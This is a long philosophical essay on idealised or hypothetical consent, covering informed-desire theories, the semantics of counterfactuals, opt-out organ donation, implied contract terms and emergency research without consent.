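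Showing her both films would not solve the problem, because we would still have to decide how long each should be and which comes last. We can't choose the version that produces the better desire, since Brandt's procedure is meant to tell us which desire is better. Removing misleading descriptions would not help either, because neither film misleads her.

Sobel's 1994 article and Connie Rosati's 1995 article raise a problem about comparing whole lives. The adviser must know what each life available to a person would be like from the inside. A written report would not be enough, because a person who has never heard music cannot learn what it is like from a description. The adviser might therefore have to live each life in turn, but the earlier lives would then affect how she experiences the later ones. Sobel points out that someone who has had many first kisses cannot experience another as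 someone who has never kissed anyone would. He also gives the example of an Amish person whose way of life partly depends on not knowing what the alternatives are like. An adviser who had first lived in Manhattan could not know Amish life as that person knows it.

The adviser could forget each life before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. She would still have to compare the lives with all those memories at once, and the memory of a devout life is different for someone who also remembers decades of atheism. Rosati argues that appreciating a life takes particular traits as well as information. A cautious person may be unable to feel the appeal of a reckless life without becoming reckless, and no one can be both at once. If the adviser keeps one set of traits, she favours the lives that suit them, and if she has none, it is hard to see how she could prefer anything.

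Don Loeb added in 1995 that the order in which someone receives information may matter, and that taking in one thing can make it impossible to take in another. Railton had anticipated the point about order. He argues that we usually know how a person's desires would change if she learned one more fact, and that complete knowledge is the result of many such small steps. But he admits that this works only if the order makes no difference, which he calls "a big 'if'".

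These arguments count heavily against a theory that ranks every life a person could lead. They hardly affect Lonnie's case, where the adviser only has to compare milk with water. Some defenders of idealisation have also required much less than full information. According to Sobel, the philosopher Bernard Williams required only that a person have no false beliefs, and David Lewis required only that she imagine her options accurately. In 2009 Sobel still thought informed-desire accounts were the most plausible theories of well-being, though he did not claim to have answered every objection to them, including his own.

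### "Why Idealize?"

Even if an all-knowing adviser were possible, it would not be obvious why the actual person should care what the adviser thinks. Enoch (2005) argues in *Why idealize?* that an idealisation must fit the reason for relying on a person's attitudes, and that full-information theories fail this test.

He compares a person's attitudes to a watch. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to check that the battery is charged, because there is a right time and a working watch is more likely to show it. If whatever the watch showed became the time, you would have no such reason to check the battery, since a watch running down would still be right. Theories that base value on desire say that people's attitudes make things valuable. On these theories a desire is like the second watch, so there should be no need to improve it.

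A defender might reply that a theory based on informed desires gives better answers than one based on actual desires. Enoch considers this ad hoc, because theorists start with actual desires, find that these lead to absurd results, and then adjust the theory until the results look right. A defender could also point out that people try to learn more before deciding what is good for them. Enoch agrees, but thinks they do so because they implicitly believe there is a right answer. He allows that a theorist who openly set out to revise our ordinary idea of value could escape the objection.

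Enoch's explanation of why actual desires should come first matters most for acting on someone's behalf. Railton thought a person's good must engage her in some way, because an account of it would otherwise be intolerably alienating. Enoch says that this requirement concerns the person as she is. If an improved version of her would find something wonderful, that doesn't show that it engages the actual person. The theorist then has to choose between actual desires, which are often for the wrong things, and idealised desires, to which the reason for consulting desires at all no longer seems to apply.

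Sobel replies that the idealisation has to get right what the options are really like, not a fact about value. He imagines a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time and change the order of the samples, and they can do this double-blind. These precautions clearly make the test better because they give her a more accurate impression of each flavour, and nobody needs to know in advance which flavour she ought to prefer.

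On Sobel's view, a desire based on a false picture of something is, in a sense, not a desire for the thing as it really is. The woman who longs to marry her sweetheart wants a different marriage from the one she would get. Informed desires also need not be alienating. If a man who has never tried butter pecan ice cream would love it, then it already suits him, and few visitors to a town feel alienated when they ask the locals where to eat. Sobel adds that giving authority to all of a person's actual desires would include the ones she disowns, which would not avoid alienation. Enoch's own later verdict on the needle-phobic patient fits this reply well.

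Enoch's rejoinder, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, rejects the reply, but the reply does seem to justify some idealisation. It explains why someone should know what she is choosing, but not why the adviser should also be calm, empathetic or free of conflicting desires, since an accurate forecast needs none of these. The ice cream test also depends on the taster's palate staying much the same while she tries the flavours, but a person's values might change while she tries out lives.

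In a 2017 reply, Dale Dorsey thinks that both sides have overlooked the quite different roles idealisation can play in these theories. He argues that the basic idea of grounding a person's good in her own attitudes does require idealising them, but not in the way most theorists suppose. His own theory of valuing suggests what he has in mind. As Kelley (2021) describes it in *The Welfare-Nihilist Arguments Against Judgment Subjectivism*, a person values something to the extent that she would believe, under the proper conditions, that it is good for her. Idealisation could then help identify what she values now, rather than replace it with what a better-informed person would value. Such a theory answers the worry about alienation more directly than Sobel's does. But it is odd to say that chocolate ice cream is good for someone because she would believe that it is, and not because she likes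 it.

A more recent objection also concerns the gap between adviser and person. In *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, Zhuang (2025) imagines David, who is miserable abroad and about to turn on the radio, unaware of a music festival near his apartment. If we cannot tell whether David's adviser would advise him to go, Zhuang suspects that the theory is circular. If we can tell because David already loves music, his good depends on his present state of mind, a dependence Railton wanted to avoid. If we can tell only because David would come to love music once idealised, it is unclear why that should matter to him now.

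The charge of circularity is weak, because a fact can determine what is good for David even if no one else knows it. The last worry is stronger. If the actual David would enjoy the festival once he got there, he is like the man who has never tried butter pecan. But if only an idealised David, with a trained ear and a lifetime of concerts, would enjoy it, sending the actual David would just bore him.

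### Whether there are fixed values to inform

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a more basic doubt with the example of a robot whose programmers have written "maximise paperclips" in its code. We could give the robot as much knowledge and intelligence as we like and check that its goal has not changed, but we don't need to do this to find out what it values, because we can read the code.

Carlsmith thinks that people have a tangle of desires, habits, beliefs and feelings, many of them in conflict, rather than a set of values written down somewhere. The idealisation is supposed to turn this tangle into a coherent set of values, so we cannot keep the person's values constant while adding information, because they are not settled until the idealisation is finished. *Do you believe in Deep Down?* (Jahn and Beck, 2023) discusses a related disagreement about what valuing is, and whether people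 have values "deep down" at all.

Carlsmith imagines meeting a version of himself with full information, which would need something like a brain the size of a galaxy. This being shows him its ideal world, which is full of tiny mirrored machines that bounce light around in complex patterns. It cannot explain the appeal in terms he would understand, but it says the machines are a little like happiness, though probably not conscious. Carlsmith could create this world or one full of happy puppies, and the being warns him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake. By hypothesis, he would agree if he went through the process that produced the being. He still doesn't know whether it has seen something precious that he cannot see or has turned into something alien to him.

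He also gives a more ordinary example, a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists even though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would convert her too, and that she would afterwards think it had helped her see the truth. If full information includes having read the novel, her idealised self is an egoist. Otherwise, defenders of the procedure have to explain why it leaves out an accurate book.

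Excluding influences that would have changed someone's mind whatever their message, such as an orator who could talk his audience into anything, does not reliably separate insight from manipulation. Children become attached to whatever town they grow up in, and nobody thinks they have been brainwashed. The novel may persuade because of what it says, in which case this test would not exclude it. A defender needs some other way to choose the right procedure, and Carlsmith considers three.

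### Choosing the procedure

One option is to find a procedure that is best for everyone, whatever their attitudes. Full information is the natural candidate, since a person who has it can't be missing any facts about the world. Carlsmith finds this appealing, but he points out that the fully informed person would be very different from the actual one. It would be strange to decide how to treat an ant by asking what it would want with full information, and anyone who thinks human beings are different has to explain why.

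Information also leaves many conflicts unresolved. Someone torn between loyalty to her family and helping strangers may know exactly what each choice would bring about and still have to decide how to weigh the two. If she cannot work out what to value for its own sake from the facts she has now, more facts may not help. A theorist could add that the adviser should be empathetic or cool-headed, or should prefer simple principles to scattered intuitions. But these additions are value judgments, and the theory was meant to derive values from the procedure.

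Another option is to use the procedure that the person herself favours. If she trusts her judgment most when she is calm, her adviser should be calm. This respects her more, but she may be as conflicted about how to reflect as she is about everything else. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that disagrees about voting methods to settle the matter by the best voting method. Even if she has a clear view, it is hard to see why it should take priority over her other attitudes. A woman may want a colleague to fail and also wish that she didn't want this. Both are desires, and calling the second one higher does not explain why it should take priority. The person could also be wrong about how to reflect. If the procedure she favours would lead her to abandon something she loves, she might reasonably conclude that the procedure is flawed.

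This suggests using the procedure she would favour if she were idealised, but we would already need a procedure to idealise her. We might look for one that she would endorse after going through it. The novel passes this test, since its converts are glad they read it, and so would sufficiently thorough brainwashing. We could add further checks, but it is hard to know where to stop. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself thinking for a thousand years, with ten more copies checking each step. He sees no reason not to have a hundred copies, a billion years, or another layer of checks.

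All this would matter less if different procedures gave the same answers. Nobody has shown that they would, but Carlsmith thinks they might agree on a good deal. Hardly any plausible idealised version of him would devote its life to eating bricks, so he would be making a mistake if he did. The standard can therefore rule out some choices even if it leaves borderline cases unclear.

Carlsmith concludes that when the procedures disagree, the person has to choose which of her possible selves to listen to, and that in choosing she partly creates her values instead of discovering them. He mentions a friend who was distressed to think that his ideal self might be a villain. The friend is free to reject that self's authority. Carlsmith is writing about people deciding for themselves, but his conclusion creates a difficulty for anyone who acts for someone else. A guardian who picks one idealised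 version of a woman and follows its advice has made a choice that belonged to her, so he cannot say that he merely found out what she wanted.

### The corrections that survive

Bernard Williams described a man who wants a gin and tonic and is about to drink from a bottle that actually contains petrol. A friend who stops him doesn't need a theory of full information, because the man wants gin, the bottle doesn't contain any, and learning this wouldn't change his taste for gin. It also makes no difference whether he learns it from a chemist or from the label. The same is true of the man about to step on to the unstable bridge, and of Lonnie if he mainly wants to feel better.

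In these cases the person's aim is clear enough to show what counts as a mistake, and correcting the mistake does not change the aim. Sobel's argument supports going a little further, to accurate forecasts of unfamiliar experiences that the person would enjoy without changing much himself. These include eating butter pecan ice cream and perhaps attending a single music festival, but not using a drug or a machine that would make anyone who tried it want nothing else.

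Corrections to someone's reasoning are less secure. If the woman's preferences about her sweetheart are circular, at least one of them has to change, but consistency alone does not determine which. A friend who decides that she should stay single has added his own judgment. Removing a desire that a person disowns, such as the fear of needles, depends on giving authority to her view of her own desires. There may be good reasons to do that, including non-alienation, but they do not concern information.

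Correcting a factual belief can also change much of what a person wants. Suppose that the Christian Scientist's religion is false. Telling her so would correct a belief, just as telling the man about the petrol does. But his wish for a drink does not depend on what is in that bottle, so we can say fairly confidently what he would want once he knew the truth. She may have built her friendships, her marriage and her idea of a good life around her faith. Her wishes after losing it would depend on how she lost it, whom she talked to afterwards and what she found to replace it. A doctor who gives her blood because she would accept it if she knew the truth is assuming just one of the many ways she might change.

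## Questions the imagined agreement leaves open

The believer's answer was hard to work out because losing her faith would change so much else about her. But a question we imagine asking someone can lack a single answer even if nothing about the person changes.

### The concert ticket

Suppose Clare is hiking with no phone signal, and her friend Sam has her keys. She paid £60 for a ticket to a concert on Saturday evening, and it is on her kitchen table. She is due home that afternoon, but on Thursday a landslide blocks the only road out, and nobody knows when it will reopen. A neighbour offers Sam £150 for the ticket and wants an answer by Friday night. Sam wants to do whatever Clare would agree to.

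He knows her well, so suppose he can predict her reply to any message. If he told her about the landslide and the offer, she would tell him to sell. If he also told her that the band has just announced it is splitting up, she would tell him to keep the ticket, because she would rather risk wasting it than miss her last chance to hear them. Both messages are accurate, and neither changes her tastes.

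Her answer also depends on the options she is given. If she could only sell the ticket or keep it, she would sell. If Sam mentioned that her sister was free on Saturday, she would want her sister to have it, and would say no to the neighbour.

Her imagined answer also depends on when she is asked. The night before she left, playing the band's records while she packed, she would have refused any price. On Thursday, wet and tired, she would take the money. Her opinion afterwards will depend on when the road reopens. She will be furious with Sam if it reopens on Saturday morning, because she will get home in time to see the band, but she will thank him if it reopens on Monday.

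Finally, Clare hates small decisions about money and tends not to reply to messages about them. She would let Sam sell the ticket if he wrote that he would sell it unless she objected, but she would also let him keep it if he wrote that he would keep it unless she told him to sell.

Sam knows how Clare would reply to every message, but he does not know which message counts, just as nobody could say which society rational parties would choose until someone picked a choice rule. His problem would be different if Clare had decided years ago never to resell a ticket and he had not heard about it, because he could then ring her sister to find out. People who predict other people's choices often lack this kind of information, and so do machines. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) found only a weak correlation between people's answers and those of AI models built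 to imitate them.

Some questions may have no answer even when their wording is settled. In *Most Counterfactuals are False*, Hájek quotes two stories by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. In the first, Tweedledee and Tweedledum toss a coin, and someone runs off with it before they see how it landed. One is certain it was heads and the other that it was tails, so one of them is right. In the second, the thief takes the coin before the toss, and they argue about how it would have landed. Stalnaker sees little reason to say that either is right. If Clare were evenly torn and her reply depended on a passing mood, asking what she would say would be like asking how the untossed coin would have landed.

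### What makes a "would" statement true

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) describes what is probably the most popular account of such statements among philosophers, which Stalnaker and David Lewis developed in the late 1960s and early 1970s. To judge whether Clare would agree if Sam asked her, we consider the possible situations most like the actual world in which he asks, and check whether she agrees in all of them. We can ignore a situation in which a hypnotist makes her say yes, because it is much less like the actual world.

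This account explains why an extra detail can reverse an answer. A match would light if someone struck it, but not if they struck it in a room without oxygen. Both statements are true because the closest situations in which someone strikes the match have oxygen. Similarly, Clare might agree if Sam asked her, but refuse if he also told her about the band. So even if someone would agree, we cannot assume she would still agree if she knew more.

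A lot depends on which similarities count. In an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine, Julius Caesar is in charge during the Korean War. We might say he would have used the atom bomb, because he was ruthless, or catapults, because those were the weapons he knew. Lewis accepted that similarity is vague and thought "would" statements are vague in the same way.

Some similarities clearly should not count. Suppose Sam never asks Clare and keeps the ticket. If he had asked and she had refused, the ticket would also have stayed on the table. A refusal would therefore have left the world more like it actually is than agreement would, but it would be absurd to conclude from this that she would have refused. Kit Fine raised this kind of objection in 1975 with the example of President Nixon pressing a button to start a nuclear war, and Lewis responded by giving such similarities little or no weight.

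Stalnaker and Lewis disagreed about ties. Lewis used another of Quine's examples, about the French composer Bizet and the Italian composer Verdi. If they had been compatriots, would Bizet have been Italian, or would Verdi have been French? Neither change seems smaller than the other, so Lewis held that neither "would" statement is true. Stalnaker held that either "she would agree" or "she would not agree" must be true, a principle called conditional excluded middle, but that in a tie it is indeterminate which. According to Todd, Rabern and Schwarz, in *Illusions of Commutativity*, the principle implies that any coin nobody flipped would either have landed heads if flipped or have landed tails if flipped.

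The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* gives an argument for Stalnaker's side. Most people say there is a 50% chance that an unflipped coin would have landed heads if flipped, and presumably the same chance of tails. Since the two statements cannot both be true, the chance that one of them is true must be 100%. This is hard to explain if, as Lewis thought, both can be false.

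### If most such statements are false

Hájek argues that most ordinary "would" statements are false. If a coin might land tails, he says, it is false that it would land heads, even if the chance of tails is one in a million. According to quantum physics, almost everything we predict has some tiny chance of not happening, so nearly all our "would" statements are false for the same reason.

Hájek uses a lottery to argue that a very high chance of agreement is not enough to make it true that someone would agree. Each ticket is very likely to lose. If that made it true that each ticket would lose, then all of them would lose, but one has to win. Similarly, if 1,000 unconscious patients each have a 99% chance of agreeing to a procedure, the hospital cannot conclude that every one of them would agree, because it should expect about ten refusals.

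Hájek has another argument that does not rely on chance and fits Clare's case better. His example is a fragile glass with one tough spot on its base. He says it is false that the glass would break if something struck it, because something might strike the tough spot. "If Sam asked her" is just as unspecific, because it covers asking with and without the news about the band. If she refuses in even one version, it is false that she would agree.

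We often take unspecific statements to cover every version. In an example from *unspecific antecedents*, someone says that Bob's medication would cause a severe reaction if he had wine, which seems to imply that red wine would cause one. But such inferences can fail. Suppose that Spain, which stayed out of the Second World War, much preferred the Axis to the Allies. It might then be true that Spain would have joined the Axis if it had joined either side, but it does not follow that Spain would have joined the Axis if it had joined the Allies.

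Other philosophers have tried to save ordinary "would" statements from Hájek's argument. Karen Lewis suggests that in everyday conversation we are right to ignore remote possibilities, and that the statements are then true. Hájek replies that the chance of a different result exists whether or not anyone is thinking about it. H. Orri Stefánsson argues that such possibilities only stop us from knowing that a "would" statement is true. Karen Lewis's approach could save the claim that an ordinary emergency patient would agree to a transfusion. It helps Sam much less, because mentioning that the band is splitting up is not a remote possibility.

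The disagreement matters to anyone following a rule that depends on a yes-or-no answer. "Sell only if she would agree" and "sell unless she would refuse" sound almost the same, but they can lead to opposite decisions.

| Account | Sell only if she would agree | Sell unless she would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis, when the closest situations are tied | Keep the ticket | Sell |
| Stalnaker, when they are tied | No definite instruction | No definite instruction |
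| Hájek, in most cases | Keep the ticket | Sell |

If doctors took either rule literally, Hájek's view would have alarming results. The first rule would almost never let them treat anyone, and the second would let them give blood to the unconscious believer, because it would be false that she would refuse. But Hájek thinks it is often fine to assert "would" statements even though they are false. Doctors could use "she would agree" loosely to mean that she very probably would. They would then have to decide how probable is enough, and which question the probability is about.

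### How wording and defaults change real answers

In 2003, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein published an online experiment in which 161 people imagined moving to a new state and chose whether to be organ donors. When the default was not to be a donor, 42% agreed to donate, compared with 82% when the default was to be one and 79% when there was no default. Participants could change the default with one click. In *Defaults and Donation Decisions* (2004), Johnson and Goldstein argue that people construct such decisions in response to the question. If so, many people have no existing answer for someone else to predict.

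In *Defaults versus framing*, Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment as part of a study with 1,920 participants and found a much smaller effect. With the non-donor default, 62.5% agreed, compared with 73.5% with the donor default and 69.7% with no default. If a default never pushes anyone in the opposite direction, the choice of default decided the answer for about one person in nine. Telling participants that their decision would last only three years made no clear difference.

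The same participants also said whether they wanted to hear about future health surveys. The default had no clear effect on their answers, but the wording had a very large one. When the option was "Notify me", 91.7% agreed to hear more, compared with 28.9% when it was "Do NOT notify me". On a similar question about receiving information on organ donation, the wording had the opposite effect, with 24.9% agreeing under the positive wording and 64.6% under the negative one.

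These results look contradictory because most people gave the same answer to both versions of each question, yes for the first question and no for the second. Many had probably missed the word "NOT", so the results may reflect careless reading more than what people wanted. Someone who predicted these answers perfectly would partly be predicting mistakes. The effect of a default is harder to dismiss as misreading, because a person can fully understand a default and still be influenced by it.

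### Whether opt-out donation rests on consent

Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries. In Germany, where people had to opt in, 12% had agreed to donate. In Austria, where they had to opt out, the "effective consent" rate was 99.98%, which only meant that hardly anyone had registered an objection. The difference in actual donations was much smaller. After adjusting for other differences between countries, Johnson and Goldstein estimated 16.4 donors per million people with an opt-out default and 14.1 without one. Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum (2020) reviewed later evidence in *Does changing defaults save lives?* and also found higher rates of donation and transplantation under opt-out policies, but they counted the default as only one factor among many.

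An explicit yes seems to carry more weight in practice. Kessler and Roth (2025) cite figures from New England, where people opt in to organ donation. Among medically suitable brain-dead patients, hospitals were 33 to 44 percentage points more likely to recover organs from registered donors than from patients who had not registered. Part of the gap may exist because registered donors tend to have families who are more willing to allow donation.

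Governments often call opt-out organ donation "presumed" or "deemed" consent. Silence can be actual consent if people know what it will mean and can easily object. Since 2020, English law has treated most adults as having agreed unless they objected, but it exempts people who had lived in England for less than a year before they died and those who had long been unable to understand the rule. These exemptions make sense if silence is supposed to express agreement, but people who have never heard of the rule have not agreed to anything by staying silent.

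English law also uses a hypothetical test, under which a relative or close friend can prevent organ donation by providing information that would convince a reasonable person that the deceased would not have consented. But if more people agree when donation is the default, the law partly creates the willingness it relies on. If someone would agree only when donation is the default, "she would have agreed" is true only if we imagine asking her under the law we are trying to justify.

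In 2010, the political philosopher Ben Saunders defended opt-out organ donation using Estlund's idea of normative consent. He argued that if it would be wrong to refuse, it does not matter that someone never agreed. But Estlund did not extend his theory to interference with a person's body, so Saunders's argument depends on dead bodies being different. If they are, and refusing is wrong, it is unclear why anyone should be able to opt out.

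The philosopher Michael Gill offered a simpler defence in 2004. Under either default, doctors will sometimes take organs from people who did not want to donate and sometimes fail to take them from people who did. Gill thinks these mistakes are equally bad, so we should choose the default that produces fewer of them. His argument doesn't depend on counting silence as consent. But someone who cares about having the final say may still think it is worse to take organs from an unwilling person than to leave a willing person's wishes unfulfilled.

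### Filling gaps in contracts

Judges also have to interpret a contract's silence about something that later happens. One traditional approach in English law is to imagine an "officious bystander" who interrupts the negotiations to suggest an extra term. As Commercial News Media's *The Officious Bystander triumphs over The Man On The Clapham Omnibus* recounts, a judge can add the term if both sides would have impatiently answered "Oh, of course!" Another approach is to ask whether the contract needs the term to work as a business arrangement. Both approaches add to an agreement that people really made, so they require much less imagination than a wholly hypothetical contract.

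In *Marks and Spencer plc v BNP Paribas Securities Services Trust Company* (2015), the UK Supreme Court considered a lease that allowed the tenant, Marks and Spencer, to leave early. It had paid a full quarter's rent in advance, as the lease required, and left about two months before the quarter ended. It wanted those two months' rent back, but the lease did not mention a refund. All five judges ruled for the landlord. According to A&O Shearman's *The UK Supreme Court Clarifies The Test For Implying A Term* (2015), a tenant will now get such a refund only if the lease expressly provides for it, except in very exceptional circumstances.

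Lord Neuberger, who gave the leading judgment, said that judges should imagine the answers of reasonable people in the parties' position when they made the contract, not those of the actual parties. This prevents one side from escaping an obvious term by insisting that it would have refused it. He also said that it is not enough for a term to be fair, or for the parties to have been willing to accept it, and that judges must word the bystander's question "with the utmost care".

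Care is needed even when the people are reasonable, because their answer can depend on when they are asked. If the bystander had raised the refund at the start of negotiations, a reasonable landlord might have agreed in return for a slightly higher rent. If he had raised it after they had settled the rent, the same landlord could reasonably have refused to offer a refund without getting anything in return. Here, existing law helped to settle the matter. English law had long held that rent paid in advance is not refundable in proportion to time, and the parties had signed a long, detailed lease against that background. Their silence about a refund was therefore a reason to think that the rent would stay with the landlord.

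Some lawyers would prefer not to imagine an answer. In a 2009 case about a telephone company in Belize, Lord Hoffmann said that adding a term is part of working out what the contract means. The Supreme Court later separated adding terms from interpreting the contract and returned to the traditional tests. *Belize It or Not* (McCunn, 2016) criticises this as a step backwards. Under Hoffmann's approach, judges do not have to decide when the bystander speaks, but they still have to decide what a reasonable reader would take the contract's silence to mean.

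The law can also set a default in advance. Many legal scholars think defaults should copy the bargain most people would have made, which saves people the trouble of writing it down. In 1989, Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued that it is sometimes better to choose a "penalty default", which at least one side would *not* want, because this gives that side a reason to speak up.

In *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854), a mill stood idle because a carrier was late delivering its broken crankshaft for replacement. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the lost profits, because the mill's owners had not made clear how much depended on the delivery. Under this rule, a customer with a lot to lose has to say so beforehand, so the carrier can take more care or charge more. The rule works even if that customer would have preferred full protection. Similarly, American courts will often fill in a reasonable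 price if a contract for goods does not state one, but will usually refuse to enforce a contract that states no quantity. This in effect sets the quantity at zero, which nobody signing a contract wants, so it encourages people to write the quantity down.

The legal scholar Eric Posner later disputed whether contract law contains any penalty defaults. Even if he is right, the concept shows that a default can be useful without reflecting what people would have agreed to. But an unwelcome default can encourage people to state their wishes only if they know about it and can respond. A rule against treating unconscious patients without written instructions might persuade some people to write them, but patients who had not would go untreated, even if they would have wanted treatment.

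### Closing the question

One remedy is to ask a narrower question. Sam could imagine telling Clare on Friday evening about the road, the band, the offer and her sister, and asking what he should do. This is better than asking only about the money, because Clare would have good reason to complain if he left out the band. But a narrow question is easy to abuse. If Sam wanted to sell, he could imagine reaching her when she was wet and tired and mentioning only the £150. He needs to choose the details because they matter to Clare, not because they produce the answer he wants.

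He could instead act only if Clare would agree under every plausible version of the question. Giving blood to an ordinary emergency patient passes this test, because the patient would accept it under any of those versions. Selling Clare's ticket fails, and so does keeping it, since some versions of her would rather have the money. The test needs a limit on what counts as plausible, because Hájek can always find some remote possibility in which a person refuses.

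When every obvious option fails, there may be a better one. Sam could avoid deciding which version of Clare to listen to by giving the ticket to her sister, on condition that she returns it if Clare gets back in time. The Clare who was packing and the Clare who has heard about the band would both keep their chance of going, and the Clare on the mountain would be glad for her sister to have the ticket if she could not use it herself.

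A hospital or a government cannot make a separate arrangement with each person, so it may need a public default rule. People should be able to find out what the rule is and opt out easily, and those who set it should say openly which mistakes they are willing to risk. They can defend the rule by its results and fairness without claiming that everyone who stayed silent would have agreed.

Friends can make their own rules in advance. If Clare had told Sam before she left that he could deal with her tickets as he saw fit, he could sell this one with her actual consent, even if she would have refused this particular sale.

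## Predicting the choices of people who join later

Clare could have given Sam permission before she left, but many agreements are also meant to cover people nobody can identify yet. Suppose the residents of a street plan a shared heating system and want terms that people who move in later would accept. They can't ask these newcomers, so they have to forecast what newcomers would say. A newcomer's answer may depend on how many other people she expects to take part, and she may base that expectation on the residents' forecast.

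### A scheme that needs enough people

Suppose that each person who joins a scheme gives up 1, and receives 3 only if at least 60% of a large group join. A joiner therefore gains 2 if enough people join and loses 1 if they don't. Anyone who stays out gets 0.

"All would join" and "none would join" are both self-consistent. If everyone expects everyone else to join, nobody has a reason to stay out and get 0 instead of 2, and if everyone expects nobody else to join, nobody has a reason to join alone. Someone who thinks there is a probability p that enough others will join can expect 3p − 1 from joining, so she should join if p is above one third. But she cannot work out p from rationality alone, because it depends on what the others expect, and they are in the same position.

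Suppose an organiser publishes a forecast of the percentage of people who will join, and everyone believes it. Suppose also that 20% will join whatever the forecast, 10% will never join, and the other 70% will join only if the forecast is at least 60%. If the organiser predicts 90%, then 90% will join, and if she predicts 20%, then 20% will. Any other forecast would be wrong. So a correct forecast does not show that people were already willing to join.

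She could correctly argue that everyone does better if everyone joins this scheme, but people may also join schemes that make them all worse off. Suppose anyone who joins loses 1 and gains nothing, but anyone still outside loses 2 once 60% have joined, perhaps because most shops now accept only the scheme's payment app. People who expect the others to join will join too, and each will end up with −1 instead of the 0 they would have had without the scheme. A newcomer would then agree to join a scheme that she would not have agreed to set up.

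In the original scheme, the organiser would not need a forecast if they promised refunds should fewer than 60% join. Joining would then bring either 2 or 0, so nobody could lose by joining. Many crowdfunding sites work this way. But a refund only helps people who are there to sign up.

### Asking stand-ins

Psychologists have another reason to forecast consent, since some experiments work only if participants do not know the experiment's real purpose. In 1973, Ellen Berscheid and three colleagues suggested asking stand-ins, sampled from the people the researchers planned to study. Researchers would explain the whole procedure and its purpose, including any deception, and ask the stand-ins whether they would take part. They could then estimate how many of the real participants would have consented.

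The psychologist Leonard Berkowitz discussed this proposal in a paper for the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects' *Appendix to Belmont Report*. He thought surveying stand-ins for every study would be expensive, and he saw no obvious cut-off for objections. A committee might have to decide whether to stop an experiment because 5% of the stand-ins objected, and whether 5% objecting was worse than 10% having mild misgivings.

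Berkowitz also doubted that stand-ins could always predict their own reactions. He cited Jonathan Freedman, who used to describe Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments to his students. Milgram's participants believed they were giving another person electric shocks, and most obeyed orders to make the shocks extremely severe. None of Freedman's students said they would do the same. They were predicting how they would behave in the experiment, not whether they would agree to take part. But someone who is sure she would stop early may agree to take part and then have a very different experience from the one she expected. Berkowitz still thought stand-ins would judge better than people of a different age and background, and recommended that ethics committees consult them.

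Even when people know what a study involves, their statements about whether they would join can be a poor guide to what they do. In *Determinants of enrollment in a preventive HIV vaccine trial* (2004), researchers contacted 2,531 people who had taken part in an earlier study to prepare for such trials. Only 20% of those who had said they would be willing to join a trial enrolled. Some of the rest may have been willing but ineligible, since the researchers turned away 34% of everyone they contacted. But 53% of the whole group refused. Many worried that the vaccine would make them test positive for HIV, a concern that may have seemed less important when the trial was hypothetical.

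Clarke (1999), in *Justifying Deception in Social Science Research*, argues that even an accurate prediction of what someone would choose could not replace their consent, because autonomy means being the author of one's own actions and not just having one's preferences satisfied. He adds that people standing in for participants are likely to overlook unusual people, who may be the ones a deception hurts most. Clarke suggests letting a trusted relative, whom he calls Aunt Mabel, learn about the deception and advise the participant without revealing it. The participant can then decide whether to rely on that advice, so she actually consents, although without knowing all the facts.

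### Patients nobody can identify in advance

Researchers who study cardiac arrest cannot ask patients for consent during the emergency, and cannot ask beforehand because nobody knows who the patients will be. Since 1996, a US rule (eCFR, *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*) has let researchers enrol such patients without consent under strict conditions. The patients must be in a life-threatening situation for which existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and the trial must offer them a prospect of direct benefit. The treatment must be too urgent to wait for a legal representative's consent. Researchers must try to reach a representative in time or, failing that, a relative, who can object. They must also tell the patient or family about the trial as soon as possible and let them withdraw.

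The rule requires researchers to publicise the trial beforehand and to consult representatives of the communities the patients will come from. It does not say that a community can consent for its members, or how much approval is enough.

Many researchers consult communities by survey. *Public Approval of Exception From Informed Consent in Emergency Clinical Trials* (Feldman, Hey and colleagues, 2019) covers surveys from 27 trials, with 42,448 respondents. Overall, 86.5% approved of holding the trial in their community, 73.0% of being enrolled themselves and 68.6% of a family member being enrolled, but only 58.4% approved in principle of enrolling people without consent. Some of these differences may arise because not everyone answered every question.

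However, surveys in which the same people answered more than one question have found similar gaps. The 2015 review *Key stakeholder perceptions about consent to participate in acute illness research* describes a survey of 530 people in which 70% were willing to take part in resuscitation research but only 34% endorsed enrolment without prior consent. Willingness fell to 49% if the treatment was new. People may be happy to take part and still think that researchers should ask first.

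Survey respondents also tend to differ from the patients in the trials. Feldman and colleagues report that men made up 65.6% of patients in these emergency trials but only 42.9% of survey respondents. Among patients of known race at US sites, 29.3% were African American, compared with about 17% of US respondents. Approval was lower in groups with more men or more African Americans, so the overall figures probably overstate the share of patients who would have approved.

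Publicity may not reach the eventual patients either. Campwala, Guyette and colleagues (2020), in *Patient and surrogate attitudes via an interviewer-administered survey*, interviewed 93 patients and relatives after a trial that gave plasma to badly bleeding patients in air ambulances. Residents could have opted out by requesting a special bracelet. No interviewee had heard about the trial through the consultation or known that they could opt out, and 8.6% said they would have opted out.

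### Approval after the fact

Some researchers enrol emergency patients first and ask for their agreement later, a practice called deferred consent. Many patients accept this. In *Perspectives of ICU Patients on Deferred Consent*, 89% of intensive-care patients said they would have agreed beforehand, although 59% had not known they were in the study. Two said they had felt forced to consent because the study had already started. Patients who can talk may prefer to be asked first. In *Patient experience of the informed consent process during acute myocardial infarction*, 68% of patients in a heart-attack trial wanted researchers to consult them before including them, and 5% preferred to consent afterwards.

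Later approval also depends on what people have learned since. At first, 88.2% of the people Campwala and colleagues interviewed agreed with the decision to enrol them or their relative without consent. This rose to 94.6% when they learned that plasma had reduced deaths, and fell to 79.6% when they imagined that it had made no difference or done harm. But nobody knew the result when the patients were enrolled, so it cannot have affected whether enrolling them was permissible. The interviews covered only 70 of the 169 patients enrolled at that hospital, and 41 of the 169 had died. Surveys of survivors leave out the patients who died, so they may make a dangerous trial look more acceptable than it was.

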